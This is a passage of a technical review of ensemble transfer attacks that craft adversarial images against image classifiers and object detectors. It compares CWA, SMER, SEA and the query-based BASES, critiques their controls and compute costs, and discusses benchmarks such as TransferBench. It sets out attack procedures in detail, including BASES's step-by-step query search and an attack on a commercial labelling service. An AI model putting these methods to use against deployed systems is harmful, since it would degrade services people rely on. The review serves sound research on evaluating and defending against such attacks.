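None of this makes CWA a bad attack. It does mean that its case has to rest on the experiments.

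### Where CWA's gains concentrate

The main experiment uses six surrogates. Four are ordinary ResNets, and the other two, a ResNet-50 and a small transformer called XCiT-S12, are adversarially trained. The 31 targets are 16 ordinary networks, 8 adversarially trained ones and 7 other defences.

The largest gains are on adversarially trained targets. Against adversarially trained ResNets, Chen and colleagues report an improvement of about 40 points over existing attacks. On XCiT-M12 and XCiT-L12, two larger versions of the transformer surrogate, the success rate rose from roughly 20% with MI-FGSM to more than 70%. They explain that in other attacks, the four ordinary ResNets outweigh the one surrogate that resembles the target.

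That explanation is plausible, but the problem it describes is that larger gradients dominate smaller ones, and rescaling the gradients would fix that without any inner loop or theory of agreement. The comparison doesn't include plain averaging with rescaled gradients.

A second experiment uses only the four ordinary ResNets as surrogates, leaving out the most helpful models. The table gives average success rates in per cent, calculated from the results for individual targets. The convolutional column covers all the ordinary convolutional targets except AlexNet.

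| Attack | Gradient computations | 12 convolutional targets | 3 transformers | 8 adversarially trained targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM, averaged logits | 40 | 85.9 | 58.3 | 34.8 |
| Flatness step, no separate visits | 80 | 92.7 | 67.7 | 36.6 |
| Inner loop only | 40 | 95.2 | 55.0 | 36.8 |
| CWA | 80 | 95.0 | 53.1 | 36.7 |

The gain on adversarially trained targets falls to about two points. A single sign step on the same four surrogates scores 36.0%, almost as much as CWA, so the attacks barely differ on these targets. The large gains in the main experiment must therefore have come from making better use of the two adversarially trained surrogates. This is useful to an attacker who has such models, but it is a narrower result than finding a weakness common to all networks.

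The inner loop alone raised success on convolutional targets by 9.3 points without any extra gradient computations. This is good evidence for visiting surrogates separately, although the attack also rescales the gradients and takes larger outer steps than MI-FGSM usually does. On transformers, however, the inner loop lowered success by 3.3 points, perhaps because it finds images on which ResNets agree, and these transfer better to other convolutional networks than to transformers. The flatness step raised success on both kinds of target but doubled the computation.

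CWA also had mixed effects on a stronger base attack called SSA, which alters copies of the image in the frequency domain. With the four ResNets, adding CWA raised SSA's average on the convolutional targets from 97.5% to 99.1%, but lowered it from 84.1% to 77.1% on transformers and from 49.2% to 44.9% on adversarially trained targets. With a different set of ordinary surrogates (three Inception networks and a ResNet), CWA improved on MI-FGSM by 1.3 points on transformers and 2.3 points on adversarially trained targets. CWA therefore doesn't always do worse on transformers, but large gains appear to require the right surrogates.

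Chen and colleagues also tested CWA on object detectors by pasting the same digital patch onto many photographs. A CWA patch trained on two detectors lowered average precision on six hidden detectors to 12.4%, compared with 37.4% for a patch trained on the averaged losses. But the CWA patch was also much more effective on the two surrogates, lowering one's average precision to 2.1% instead of 19.2%, so some of its advantage on hidden detectors may come from better optimisation on the surrogates rather than better transfer.

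### SMER: single steps with learned weights

Tang and colleagues take a simpler approach in SMER. They argue that methods such as SVRE and AdaEA suppress useful differences between surrogates, and they update the working copy using one surrogate at a time. SMER's inner loop is the same as SVRE's, but without the variance correction and with the surrogates visited in shuffled rounds. The "mini-batches" in SMER's name each contain just one model.

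SMER also gives surrogate $i$ a weight $\omega_i$, which multiplies its logits $f_i$. At every inner step it computes a reward, the loss of the weighted ensemble on the working copy $\tilde x$:

$$R = J\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{K}\omega_i f_i(\tilde x),\, y\Big).$$

The attack then updates the weights by gradient descent on $-\ln R$, with a learning rate of 0.02. Tang and colleagues call this reinforcement learning, but the attack computes the gradient from the exact reward function, so it doesn't need to find good weights by trial and error.

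SMER's reward is higher when more weight goes to surrogates that the attack has already fooled, so its rule tends to favour them. Min-max weighting instead favours the surrogates that the attack has not yet fooled.

The weights probably have little effect on the inner steps, however, because SMER rescales each surrogate's gradient before using it. With two labels, multiplying a network's logits by a positive number changes only the length of its gradient, and rescaling removes that change. With 1,000 labels, a weight can still change the relative influence of the wrong labels on the gradient. A negative weight would reverse the gradient's direction and work against the attack, and the published algorithm does not rule out negative weights.

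The ablation doesn't show how much the weights contribute, because it doesn't test SMER with equal weights. It starts with an average of logits, adds learned weights, and then adds a separate step for each surrogate. The success rate rises both times, but learned weights can have a much larger effect in an average of logits than in separate steps, because in an average they change each surrogate's share. In another comparison, a random order beat a fixed order by about 5%. This fits the alignment argument, in which the extra term becomes a true gradient of agreement only when averaged over both orders.

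SMER's strongest results come from mixed ensembles. The table gives average success rates in per cent for AdaEA's four default surrogates (two convolutional networks and two small transformers), with the usual perturbation cap of 16/255.

| Base attack | Targets | Plain averaging | SVRE | AdaEA | SMER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 5 convolutional | 81.8 | 85.4 | 82.4 | 90.8 |
| MI-FGSM | 6 transformers | 78.5 | 74.8 | 82.4 | 88.4 |
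| TI-DIM | 5 convolutional | 73.0 | 82.0 | 75.4 | 95.3 |
| TI-DIM | 6 transformers | 45.7 | 55.7 | 55.6 | 84.6 |

The 39-point lead in the last row partly reflects a poor choice of base attack for these targets. TI-DIM lowered plain averaging's success on transformers by 33 points compared with MI-FGSM, while SMER mostly avoided that loss. SMER's best result on transformers came with MI-FGSM, where its lead was 9.9 points. Four of the six transformers are also larger versions of the surrogates.

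In targeted attacks with TI-DIM on three adversarially trained networks, plain averaging succeeded 2.3% of the time, SVRE 5.1% and SMER 27.3%. SVRE and SMER take the same number of inner steps, so the length of the inner loop can't account for the difference between them.

With four surrogates, SMER makes 160 gradient computations per image, four times as many as plain averaging. Computing the reward adds forward passes through every surrogate at each inner step.

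### Selective Ensemble Attack: a larger pool at the same cost

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want*, dropped the inner loop. At each step, their Selective Ensemble Attack (SEA) draws a new random set of $m$ surrogates from a pool of $s$, averages their logits and makes an ordinary momentum update. The number of gradient computations per step depends only on $m$, so the pool can grow without adding computation to each step.

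If the draws are independent, the expected number of different surrogates over $T$ steps is

$$s\left[1-\left(1-\frac{m}{s}\right)^{T}\right].$$

With 20 surrogates, four per step and 10 steps, this is about 17.9. Plain averaging with the same 40 gradient computations uses only four.

The next table gives success rates in per cent, averaged over eight targets: two convolutional networks, two transformers and four defended networks. All 20 surrogates are convolutional. With MI-FGSM, the first two attacks compute 40 gradients, while using the whole pool at every step takes five times as many. Some other base attacks process many copies of the image, which multiplies the computation in all three columns.

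| Base attack | Four fixed surrogates | SEA, four of 20 per step | All 20 at every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 72.6 | 88.4 | 93.2 |
| Random resizing (DI) | 86.5 | 90.6 | 96.8 |
| Translation smoothing (TI) | 79.0 | 90.1 | 94.5 |
| Frequency-domain copies (SSA) | 92.6 | 95.9 | 97.7 |

With MI-FGSM, SEA gets about three quarters of the benefit of the full pool with a fifth of the computation. Across all eight base attacks in the study, it beat four fixed surrogates by an average of 8.5 points.

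The choice of the four fixed surrogates affects this lead. In another experiment, Yang and colleagues chose one network from each of four architecture families. On the six targets that both experiments share, this set averaged 71.9% with MI-FGSM, compared with 66.7% for the fixed set in the main comparison. SEA averaged 85.3%. Choosing one network per family therefore closes about five points of SEA's 19-point lead.

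SEA also beat SVRE, SMER and CWA in this setting, but it could draw on 20 surrogates while each of the others used a fixed set of four. The comparison is fair in terms of compute but not as a test of the update rules, because SEA used information from many more models.

Tests with a pool of only four surrogates isolate the effect of rotation. With MI-FGSM, using all four at every step averaged 45.2%. SEA also averaged 45.2% when it drew three per step, and 44.4% when it drew two, which halved the gradient computations. Across nine base attacks, neither version of SEA had a higher average than using all four, and drawing two lowered the average by 0.7 to 8.1 points. Rotation therefore saves computation but doesn't seem to improve transfer when the models stay the same. These tests fixed the number of steps, so they don't show how well SEA would do if it used the saved computation for more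 steps.

Yang and colleagues instead attribute SEA's success to greater diversity across steps, which they measure by the cosine between the averaged gradients at consecutive steps. The evidence for this is weak because the cosine barely changed, from 0.0023 with three fixed surrogates to 0.0022 when the three came from a pool of four, while the success rate on the four targets in that test rose from 30.8% to 35.1%. If the measurement is right, it also suggests that the average gradients of three fixed surrogates were nearly orthogonal from one step to the next. That would count against the alignment argument, which assumes that gradients change only a little between steps.

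The choice of models in the pool matters more than how often the attack rotates them. Yang and colleagues started with three fixed convolutional surrogates, then added a fourth model to the pool and drew three at each step. Success on the transformer DeiT-B rose from 58.8% to between 63.7% and 66.9% when the added model was another convolutional network, and to 84.4% or 93.8% when it was a transformer, depending on which one.

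### What is random, and what momentum does to the noise

The four main attacks in this family introduce randomness in different places:

| Attack | What is random | What updates the real image |
|---|---|---|
| MGAA | The surrogates that look ahead and the one that follows | One surrogate's gradient after the look ahead |
| CWA | Nothing, in the published pseudocode | The displacement over one round of all surrogates |
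| SMER | The order within each round | The sum of gradients over four rounds |
| SEA | The $m$ surrogates used at each step | Their averaged logits at the current image |

SEA is therefore the simplest case of sampling variance. To see how much momentum reduces it, suppose that all $s$ gradients are perpendicular, equally long and unchanged from step to step, and that the attack averages losses. If $p = m/s$ is the share of the pool in each draw, the running total after $t$ steps has a cosine with the full average of about

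$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\dfrac{1-p}{t\,p}}} .$$

With four of 20 surrogates sampled per step, the cosine rises from 0.45 after one step to 0.85 after ten, because the signal accumulates while the random errors partly cancel. Real gradients change between steps, so these figures only illustrate how momentum can combine small samples into something close to an average over the pool.

The early steps remain noisy, and a sign update moves each pixel as far on the first step as on the last. Drawing surrogates without repeats helps. With two of 20 surrogates per step, independent draws give a cosine of 0.73 after ten steps, whereas working through a shuffled list covers every surrogate exactly once and gives a cosine of 1. In the experiments, drawing without repeats raised SEA's success rate with MI-FGSM from 83.5% to 85.5%. Learning which surrogates to select gave 83.0%, slightly worse than choosing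 at random.

Momentum also averages over the choice of surrogates in MGAA, where each of the ten models supplies the final gradient about four times in 40 steps. But MGAA, CWA and SMER differ from plain averaging in another way, because they also compute gradients away from the current image, and averaging over surrogates doesn't remove that difference. This may be why SEA at best matched plain averaging on the same four surrogates, while attacks with an inner loop often beat it without using additional models.

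## Weights tuned by queries to the target

The attacks described so far choose their weights or surrogates without information from the target. An attacker who can query the target can use its outputs to decide which surrogates to weight more heavily. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 164 black-box attacks, calls methods that combine surrogates with queries "hybrid attacks". The number of queries is usually limited. Some services return only a label, while others return scores for the top few labels or for every label.

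An attacker who searches directly over an image's 150,528 pixel values needs many queries. Tuning the weights of a 20-surrogate ensemble means searching over only 20 values, and *BlackboxBench* (2023) attributes the approach's low query counts to this small search space. The published success rates are very high, but an image counts as a success if any of up to 50 attempts fools the target. Most of the gain may come from these repeated attempts, with the weight changes adding little.

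### An outer search around an inner attack

Let $L_k(x', y^*)$ be surrogate $k$'s attack loss on a candidate image $x'$, which falls as the surrogate gets closer to giving the attacker's chosen label $y^*$. For any set of weights $w$, the inner attack crafts an image on the surrogates alone:

$$x^*(w) = \arg\min_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon}\ \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k L_k(x', y^*).$$

The outer search then looks for the weights whose image works best on the target:

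$$\min_{w}\ L_{\text{target}}\big(x^*(w),\, y^*\big).$$

The attacker can compute gradients for the inner problem but not for the outer one. Testing each new set of weights takes a full run of the inner attack and one query to the target.

The outer search can set the weights by different rules. *Query Attack by Multi-Identity Surrogates* (2021) sets a surrogate's weight to the share of its images that lowered the target's loss, so a surrogate with six such images out of eight gets a weight of 0.75. *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (Cai, Song and colleagues, 2022) instead changes one weight at a time and keeps whichever change works better against the target.

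### BASES step by step

Their attack, BASES, works as follows:

1. Give every surrogate the weight $1/K$, run the inner attack and send the image to the target. Stop if the target gives the chosen label.
2. Pick one surrogate, either in a fixed cycle or at random. Make two copies of the weights, one with that surrogate's weight raised by $\eta$ and one with it lowered by $\eta$, and rescale each copy so that it sums to 1.
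3. Run the inner attack once with each copy and send both images to the target.
4. Stop if either image works. Otherwise keep the weights and the image with the lower target loss, and return to step 2 with another surrogate.

The inner attack takes ten sign steps of 4.8 units on the 0-to-255 scale, with the usual cap of 16 and no momentum. Cai and colleagues define the loss as the highest logit among the other labels minus the logit of the chosen label, so a negative value means success. They set a lower limit on the loss so that the attack doesn't keep improving an image that already works.

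With 20 surrogates, every weight starts at 0.05 and $\eta$ is 0.005. In the first round, the selected surrogate has a weight of 0.0547 in the raised copy and 0.0452 in the lowered copy, while the others have weights of 0.0498 and 0.0503, respectively. The first image uses one query and each round uses two more, so changing every weight once takes 41 queries. Cai and colleagues stop after 50 queries.

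Step 4 of the pseudocode compares the two new images only with each other, so the attack can discard a better image from the previous round. The inner attack accepts a starting perturbation, and the outer loop keeps the winning perturbation after each round. If every new run starts from that perturbation, as seems to be intended, the image receives ten more steps of optimisation per round and has had 250 by the 49th query.

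### Success rates and query counts

Cai and colleagues attacked three ImageNet classifiers with 20 surrogates. The table gives success rates within 50 queries and the average number of queries.

| Target | Targeted: success (%) | Targeted: queries | Untargeted: success (%) | Untargeted: queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 95.9 | 3.0 | 99.8 | 1.2 |
| DenseNet-121 | 99.4 | 1.8 | 99.9 | 1.2 |
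| ResNeXt-50 | 99.7 | 1.8 | 100.0 | 1.2 |

In untargeted attacks, the first image, made with equal weights, already succeeded more than 94% of the time, so those results provide little evidence about how well the search works. In targeted attacks, the first image fooled VGG-19 54% of the time and DenseNet-121 75.5% of the time, which leaves much more room for improvement.

The query averages must leave out the failures. On VGG-19, BASES failed on 4.1% of images after 50 queries each, which would add 2.05 queries to an average over all images. If the average of 3.0 included these failures, the successes would have averaged less than one query each. Including them would raise the average to about 4.9, which is still very low.

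Two rival attacks needed far more queries than BASES under a limit of 500. GFCS, which probes the target along surrogate gradients, succeeded on 89% to 95% of images with 76 to 101 queries on average, using the same 20 surrogates. TREMBA, which searches over the inputs of a trained image generator, succeeded on 85% to 91% with 70 to 100 queries, but its generator was trained with only four surrogates. When BASES also used four, it had a higher success rate only at small numbers of queries, and TREMBA could reach a higher rate with more. BASES also does much more computation before each query. It computes 200 gradients for each candidate (20 surrogates for 10 steps), whereas GFCS uses one surrogate per query.

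BASES also changed the top label that Google's commercial image-labelling service gave to 91 of 100 photographs, with a cap of 12/255 and an average of 2.9 queries. Any change counted, even to a closely related label.

### More surrogates, or closer relatives?

BASES succeeded more often when it used more surrogates. In a test on 100 images, its success rate against DenseNet-121 was 98% with ten surrogates and 100% with 20. With only four, all three targets were hard to fool.

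But the larger pools also contained closer relatives of the targets. The four-model pool had one relative of VGG-19 and none of DenseNet-121 or ResNeXt-50. The next six models included DenseNet-161 and ResNeXt-101, and the full pool had a second VGG and a second DenseNet. So the experiment can't separate the effect of using more models from the effect of using models more similar to the targets.

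The pattern was the same in a test where the attack had to make object detectors miss a stop sign. Against RetinaNet, it succeeded 81% of the time with two surrogates, using an average of 8.5 queries, and every time with five surrogates, using an average of 2.0. Most of the reduction in queries presumably comes from a better first image, since an attack that averages two queries does very little searching.

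### What the search adds to repeated attempts

An attacker who may send 50 images gets 50 chances, whether or not the weights improve. If every candidate had the same probability $p$ of success and the attempts were independent, the chance that at least one of $Q$ works would be

$$1-(1-p)^Q .$$

If attempts were independent and each succeeded with probability $p = 0.54$, the rate for the first image on VGG-19, at least one of three attempts would succeed 90% of the time, and at least one of five 98% of the time. Real attempts on one photograph are far from independent. At the other extreme, 54% of photographs would succeed every time and the rest never, so further attempts would add nothing. The actual benefit of resending lies between these extremes, so measuring how much of the rise from 54% to 96% comes from the search requires an experiment.

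The weight changes are small, which suggests that the search adds less than expected. After a full cycle of 41 queries, the largest weight is at most about 25% larger than the smallest. If the 20 surrogates' gradients are perpendicular, equally long and normally distributed, raising one weight by 10% changes the sign of the combined gradient at only 0.7% of pixel values. The two candidates in a round must therefore start out nearly identical, though later steps can amplify the difference.

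Cai and colleagues' own checks support the same conclusion. Varying $\eta$ from 0.001 to 0.02 made little difference, even though 0.001 changes a weight by only 2%. Shuffling the order of the surrogates made no difference either. This is odd if the search works by finding the most important surrogates, because the target was VGG-19 and some orders reach its two relatives in the pool much sooner than others. Replacing the queries with the exact gradient of the target's loss also gave similar results. Cai and colleagues take this to mean that changing one weight at a time is as good as following the full gradient, but it could equally mean that the choice of weights hardly matters.

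The extra optimisation, rather than the tuned weights, could plausibly explain the benefit. Ten steps is very few for a targeted attack, and the 2026 benchmark allows 300. If BASES continues from the previous perturbation, an attacker who kept the weights equal and resubmitted the image every ten steps would get much of the same benefit.

In another experiment, which comes close to a control, Cai and colleagues ran BASES against VGG-19 without stopping at the first success and stored the images from each round. They then sent the stored images, in order, to six other classifiers that returned only a label. Five of the six gave the chosen label for nearly every photograph. The sixth, the transformer ViT-L/16, did so for 18% of photographs with the first stored image and 63% by the last. The attacker used the six classifiers' answers only to decide when to stop, not to tune the weights.

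This is strong evidence that trying one candidate after another can account for most of the attack's success. It doesn't measure how much feedback would have added, because Cai and colleagues didn't run the ordinary search on the same six classifiers. The stored images also came from a search guided by VGG-19, which may approximate other convolutional networks well.

There is also some evidence that the weights matter. Maps of the target's loss over all possible weights for three surrogates show that, on many photographs, some weights produce a successful image and others don't. A search with few surrogates and large steps could therefore find a successful image that equal weights miss. But with 20 surrogates and $\eta = 0.005$, BASES stays close to equal weights.

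Cai and colleagues also compared BASES with Square Attack, a random search over pixels, starting from the same equal-weight image. Even with up to 500 queries, Square Attack fooled DenseNet-121 on only a third of the photographs for which the first image had failed, bringing the total success rate to 83.8%. Crafting new images on the surrogates is clearly a better use of queries than altering pixels at random. But the two attacks make candidate images in entirely different ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the weights.

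### Balancing the losses without queries

Cai, Tan and Asif (2023), in *Ensemble-based Blackbox Attacks on Dense Prediction*, later separated tuned weights from a simpler correction that needs no queries. They attacked object detectors, whose losses can differ enormously in size. In targeted attacks, the loss of one surrogate, YOLOv3, was nearly 60 times that of the other, Faster R-CNN, so equal weights left Faster R-CNN with little influence. The correction sets each weight in inverse proportion to the surrogate's loss on the original image:

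$$w_i = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{K} L_j}{K\,L_i}.$$

The table gives targeted success rates in per cent, averaged over the individual results for five hidden detectors. The methods that tune weights could use up to five queries.

| Weights | Cap 10/255 | Cap 20/255 | Cap 30/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 9.8 | 17.1 | 19.1 |
| Tuned by queries | 24.2 | 38.7 | 48.0 |
| Balanced, no tuning | 27.9 | 43.0 | 48.0 |
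| Balanced, then tuned | 48.7 | 67.3 | 76.1 |

Balancing the losses once did at least as well on average as tuning unbalanced weights with up to five queries. So much of the gain from queries in the second row probably came from correcting a mismatch in scale that the attacker could have seen on their own surrogates. Tuning still added 21 to 28 points after balancing. With only two surrogates, the weights could account for this gain, but the tuned attack also had up to five attempts, while the balanced one had only one. The table doesn't include an attack with balanced weights and five attempts.

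### TransferBench

*TransferBench* (Brau, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark designed around this missing comparison. It gives the attacks the same query budgets and includes baselines that never use the target's responses to refine the image. The eight query-using attacks it compares include BASES, GFCS and one that combines surrogates with random search. In the original papers, BASES used 20 surrogates, a recent attack called DSWEA used 10, and the rest used three or four.

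The benchmark has three kinds of scenario:

- **Homogeneous:** the surrogates come from the same families of architecture as the target.
- **Heterogeneous:** the surrogates and the target come from different families.
- **Robust-homogeneous:** the target is a model built to resist adversarial images.

These make 17 settings across CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and *TransferBench* concludes that refining an attack with queries brings "little to no benefit". In their summary of the results, Brau and colleagues go further, writing that refinement never beat plain averaging and that an attacker did better by leaving the weights alone and using queries only to check for success. This would be expected if the gains of BASES come mainly from extra attempts and extra optimisation.

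The choice of surrogate pool mattered much more. Attacks transferred well when the surrogates were similar to the target and succeeded much less often when they came from other families. On mismatched pools, the specialised attacks did worse than the baseline. Brau and colleagues infer that similarity between surrogates and target explains most of the gains in earlier papers. BASES's original tests fit this explanation. All three targets had related models among the 20 surrogates, and the most resistant classifier in the stored-image test was a transformer attacked using a pool with only one transformer.

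Robust targets remained hard for every method. Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (*RobustBlack*, 2024) likewise argue that most black-box attacks earned their reputation in tests against weak defences, and they find that attacks work better when the surrogates are about as robust as the target.

*TransferBench* reports the success rate and the average number of queries per success. The average is meaningful only alongside the success rate. An attack that fools only the easiest photographs, each on the first attempt, gets a perfect average of 1, while one that also fools harder photographs looks less efficient even though it succeeds more often.

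### The same attempts for every method

With the same surrogates, BASES fooled VGG-19 54% of the time with a single image and 96% of the time within 50 queries. The results for AdaEA, SMER and CWA come from one image per photograph, so they are comparable to the 54%. The 96% applies only when the attacker can see whether each attempt failed and try again. Suya and colleagues give the example of malware that has to pass a classifier its author can't query, where only the first attempt counts.

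They also found a broader pattern in which new attacks look better because the older ones had less access to the target or to surrogates. When they gave one weak baseline the surrogate models it had lacked, the new attack's claimed advantage disappeared.

For weights tuned by queries, a fair test would give every method the same surrogates, number of candidate images, queries and gradient computations. With 20 surrogates and 50 queries, that is 50 candidates and 10,000 gradient computations per photograph. Four attacks would be enough to find out where the gain comes from:

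| Attack | What changes between candidates | Feedback used |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated checks | Ten more steps with equal weights | Success or failure |
| Prepared weights | Weights from a list fixed in advance | Success or failure |
| Coin-flip search | One weight up or down, chosen at random | Success or failure |
| BASES | One weight up or down, chosen by the target's loss | The target's scores |

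The coin-flip search matters most. Like BASES, it sends a raised and a lowered version in every round, but it keeps one at random, so any lead BASES has over it must come from the information in the target's scores. All four attacks should start each new candidate from the same place, either the original photograph or the previous perturbation, since otherwise some get more optimisation than others. Researchers should also plot success after every query and include failed photographs in the total.

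A single-query attack would be a useful comparison. It would use all 10,000 gradient computations on one image, enough for 500 steps with equal weights, and send only the result. If this attack fooled VGG-19 much more often than 54% of the time, some of the gain credited to queries would be due to longer optimisation.

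## Comparisons at equal computing cost

Papers on ensemble attacks usually give every method the same number of steps, but the computation per step varies widely. With four surrogates, one step can take anywhere from four to 36 gradient computations. The SVRE and CWA papers both include controls for this, mainly by changing the number of steps. Their results show that the two attacks do more than run plain averaging for longer, but not that they are the best use of the extra computation, and some of the evidence suggests they aren't.

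### What each attack computes

The table lists how much computation each attack, as published, requires with four surrogates and ten steps. Most of the running times come from Yang and colleagues, who timed several attacks on 1,000 images. The NAMEA time comes from Zou and colleagues, who compared NAMEA with plain averaging on their own hardware.

| Attack | Gradients per step | Gradients per image | Other passes per image | Running time (plain averaging = 1) |
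|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 4 | 40 | none | 1 |
| SEA, four models per step | 4 | 40 | none | 1.1 |
| CWA | 8 | 80 | none | 2.1 |
| AdaEA | 8 | 80 | up to 160 forward | 9.9 |
| HEAT | 8 | 80 | 160 forward | – |
| SMER | 16 | 160 | up to 640 forward | 18.6 |
| NAMEA | 32 | 320 | 160 attention maps | about 30 |
| SVRE | 36 | 360 | none | 8.6 |

If AdaEA weighted losses instead of logits, it could reuse the gradients it has already computed and avoid a second backward pass through every surrogate. Each outer step of SVRE takes four gradients for the stored average and two for each of the 16 inner steps.

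The gradient count predicts running time well for most attacks. SVRE computes nine times as many gradients as plain averaging and took 8.6 times as long, while CWA computes twice as many and took 2.1 times as long. AdaEA and SMER, however, took two to three times as long as expected. If a forward pass takes a third as long as a full gradient computation, AdaEA should take about three times as long as plain averaging and SMER about nine times. One guess is that SMER's code runs a backward pass through every surrogate whenever it computes the reward. That would fit the timing, since it would bring the total to 800 gradients, 20 times as many as plain averaging. Because gradient count and running time can differ this much, a fair comparison needs both.

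SVRE could use less computation than its published algorithm does. Each time the algorithm picks a surrogate, it recomputes that surrogate's gradient at the image from the start of the inner loop, although this gradient doesn't change until the next outer step. Storing the four gradients would reduce the total from 360 gradient computations to 240.

The gradient count leaves out the memory or loading time that SEA needs because the attacker must have the whole pool of models available. Yang and colleagues' 20 networks took up about a fifth of the memory of a 24-gigabyte graphics card. They estimated that loading the models only when needed would add 2.2 minutes to a run of about six minutes.

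Two later papers seem to have run SVRE with about a third of the computation its designers recommend, so beating it there is weaker evidence than it looks. In the AdaEA paper, Chen and colleagues used four inner steps with four surrogates and called this SVRE's default. The default is actually four inner steps for each surrogate, or 16 in total. In the CWA paper, Chen and colleagues counted 30 gradients per surrogate for SVRE, but the default setting needs 90. Their timings, 3.0 seconds for SVRE and 0.8 for MI-FGSM, are also consistent with 30.

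### SVRE's control

Xiong and colleagues tested whether plain averaging would catch up with SVRE if it ran for longer. They used MI-FGSM as the base attack, the three adversarially trained networks as targets, and up to 360 gradient computations. The success rate of plain averaging gradually fell as the number of computations rose, and at 360 it was still well below that of SVRE.

Plain averaging would not gain SVRE's advantage on these targets by taking more steps. But the gap at 360 gradient computations overstates that advantage, because an attacker who can compute 360 gradients doesn't have to. If more steps make plain averaging worse, the attacker would stop at ten, where plain averaging succeeds 44.0% of the time. SVRE's lead is then the 10.2 points that Xiong and colleagues report in their main results.

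The control also covers only one base attack and one group of targets, which includes no ordinarily trained networks. The base attack matters a great deal. On the same three targets, plain averaging with the gradient-smoothing attack TIM succeeds 67.1% of the time with 40 gradient computations, while SVRE with MI-FGSM succeeds 54.2% of the time with 360.

### Why extra steps are a weak control

Plain averaging with MI-FGSM fools each of the four surrogates on at least 99.5% of images by the tenth step. More steps can still raise the surrogates' losses, but they do so by fitting the image more closely to models it already fools. A control that uses its extra computation for more steps was therefore unlikely to improve transfer much.

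The step size is another problem. Xiong and colleagues' algorithm sets it to the cap divided by the number of steps, $\alpha = \epsilon/T$, and they don't mention retuning it for the control. If they kept this rule, each of the control's 90 steps moved a pixel value by only 0.18 units on the 0-to-255 scale, compared with 1.6 in the ten-step attack.

A simple model shows what this can do. Suppose that at every step, independently, a pixel's gradient has a 60% chance of being positive and a 40% chance of being negative. The mean squared change over the whole attack is then

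$$\mathbb{E}[\delta^2] = \epsilon^2\left(0.04 + \frac{0.96}{T}\right).$$

With a cap of 16, the typical change to the image (the square root of this mean) is 5.9 units after ten steps but 3.6 after 90, because more of the longer attack's steps cancel. Momentum makes successive steps more similar, so the real effect should be weaker than in this example. Still, some of the decline in SVRE's control could come from a smaller perturbation rather than from overfitting.

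If Xiong and colleagues instead kept the step at 1.6 units, the 90 steps could have moved a pixel value by nine times the cap before clipping. The perturbation would then not have shrunk, and overfitting would be the more likely explanation. The two cases need different remedies, so a control like this should include several step sizes.

Momentum would also need retuning. With the usual decay factor of 1, the newest gradient makes up a tenth of the running total at step 10 but only a ninetieth at step 90, so a long attack responds very slowly to changes in the gradient. A lower decay factor might work better for a 90-step attack.

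These problems make extra steps a weak control for MI-FGSM in particular. Extra steps should be a better control when the base attack randomly resizes the image, because each step then uses a new version of the image and can add new information.

### CWA's control and its longer step

Chen and colleagues plotted the success of several attacks, including CWA, against the number of steps. The plot doesn't directly compare attacks at equal cost, because a CWA step takes twice as many gradient computations as a step of plain averaging. With the six surrogates in this experiment, five steps of CWA take 60 gradient computations, the same as ten steps of MI-FGSM. They report that CWA with only five steps beat the other attacks at any number of steps.

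This is a stronger control than SVRE's because it varies the number of steps for every method. Its weakness is that it averages over all 31 targets, eight of which are adversarially trained. CWA beat MI-FGSM by roughly 23 to 55 points on those eight, which adds nearly ten points to its average lead. These gains depend on adversarially trained surrogates, and Chen and colleagues didn't repeat the plot without those surrogates.

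CWA's outer step is also twice as long as usual, a fifth of the cap instead of a tenth. If a pixel value moves up in seven steps and down in three, it ends 6.4 units from where it started with a step of 1.6 units, and 12.8 units away with a step of 3.2, as long as it doesn't hit the cap on the way. The longer step can therefore produce a larger perturbation under the same cap without any change in how the attack handles the surrogates' disagreement.

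Chen and colleagues found that CWA's success dropped sharply when the step was shorter than 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 2.6 units, and was fairly constant above that. The usual step of 1.6 units is below this threshold. They attribute the drop to the backward step, which CWA takes to find flatter regions, becoming longer than the forward step. But the backward step is only 1.07 units long, so this can't explain a drop that begins at 2.6. A simpler possible explanation is that a short step leaves too many pixel values far from the cap. If so, a longer step would probably help plain averaging too.

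Chen and colleagues reasonably used the best settings from the original papers for the other attacks, but this means CWA had a step size chosen for their experiment and MI-FGSM didn't. This confound affects even the version of CWA with only the inner loop, which takes no more gradient computations than plain averaging and beat it by 9.3 points on convolutional targets. Until someone runs plain averaging with a step size of 3.2 units, it's hard to know how much of that gain comes from visiting the surrogates separately.

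Rescaling the gradients, which gives more influence to the surrogate that is a smaller relative of the target, is a likelier cause of CWA's largest gains than a longer step. A longer step is unlikely to explain the result of a test without momentum, in which the inner loop raised success on the adversarially trained transformer XCiT-L12 from 15.7% to 67.1%, again with no additional gradient computations.

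### How far an attack can move the image

One way to compare step settings across papers is to divide the total distance a pixel value could travel by the cap:

$$R = \frac{T\alpha}{\epsilon}.$$

At $R = 1$, a pixel value cannot reach the cap if the attack reverses direction even once, while at $R = 5$ the attack can reverse direction many times and still use the full range.

| Experiment | Steps | Step size | Cap | $R$ |
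|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual untargeted test | 10 | 1.6 | 16 | 1 |
| HEAT | 10 | 0.8 | 8 | 1 |
| CWA | 10 | 3.2 | 16 | 2 |
| AdaEA | 20 | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Yang and colleagues' targeted attacks | 100 | 2 | 16 | 12.5 |

The AdaEA and HEAT papers show how much these settings can matter. Both use the same four surrogate architectures, eight target architectures and cap, and their main experiments use the plain iterative attack without momentum. The table gives average success rates on ImageNet in per cent.

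| Step settings | Plain averaging | AdaEA | HEAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 steps of 2 units (AdaEA's paper) | 46.4 | 49.4 | – |
| 10 steps of 0.8 units (HEAT's paper) | 18.4 | 38.3 | 44.1 |

AdaEA leads plain averaging by three points when the attack takes more, larger steps and by 20 points when it takes fewer, smaller ones. Plain averaging with 20 steps also scores higher than HEAT with ten, and both take 80 gradient computations, not counting HEAT's 160 forward passes. On CIFAR-100, plain averaging again scores higher, with 63.8% in AdaEA's paper compared with 61.6% for HEAT in its own. On CIFAR-10, however, HEAT scores 40.3% and plain averaging 26.6%.

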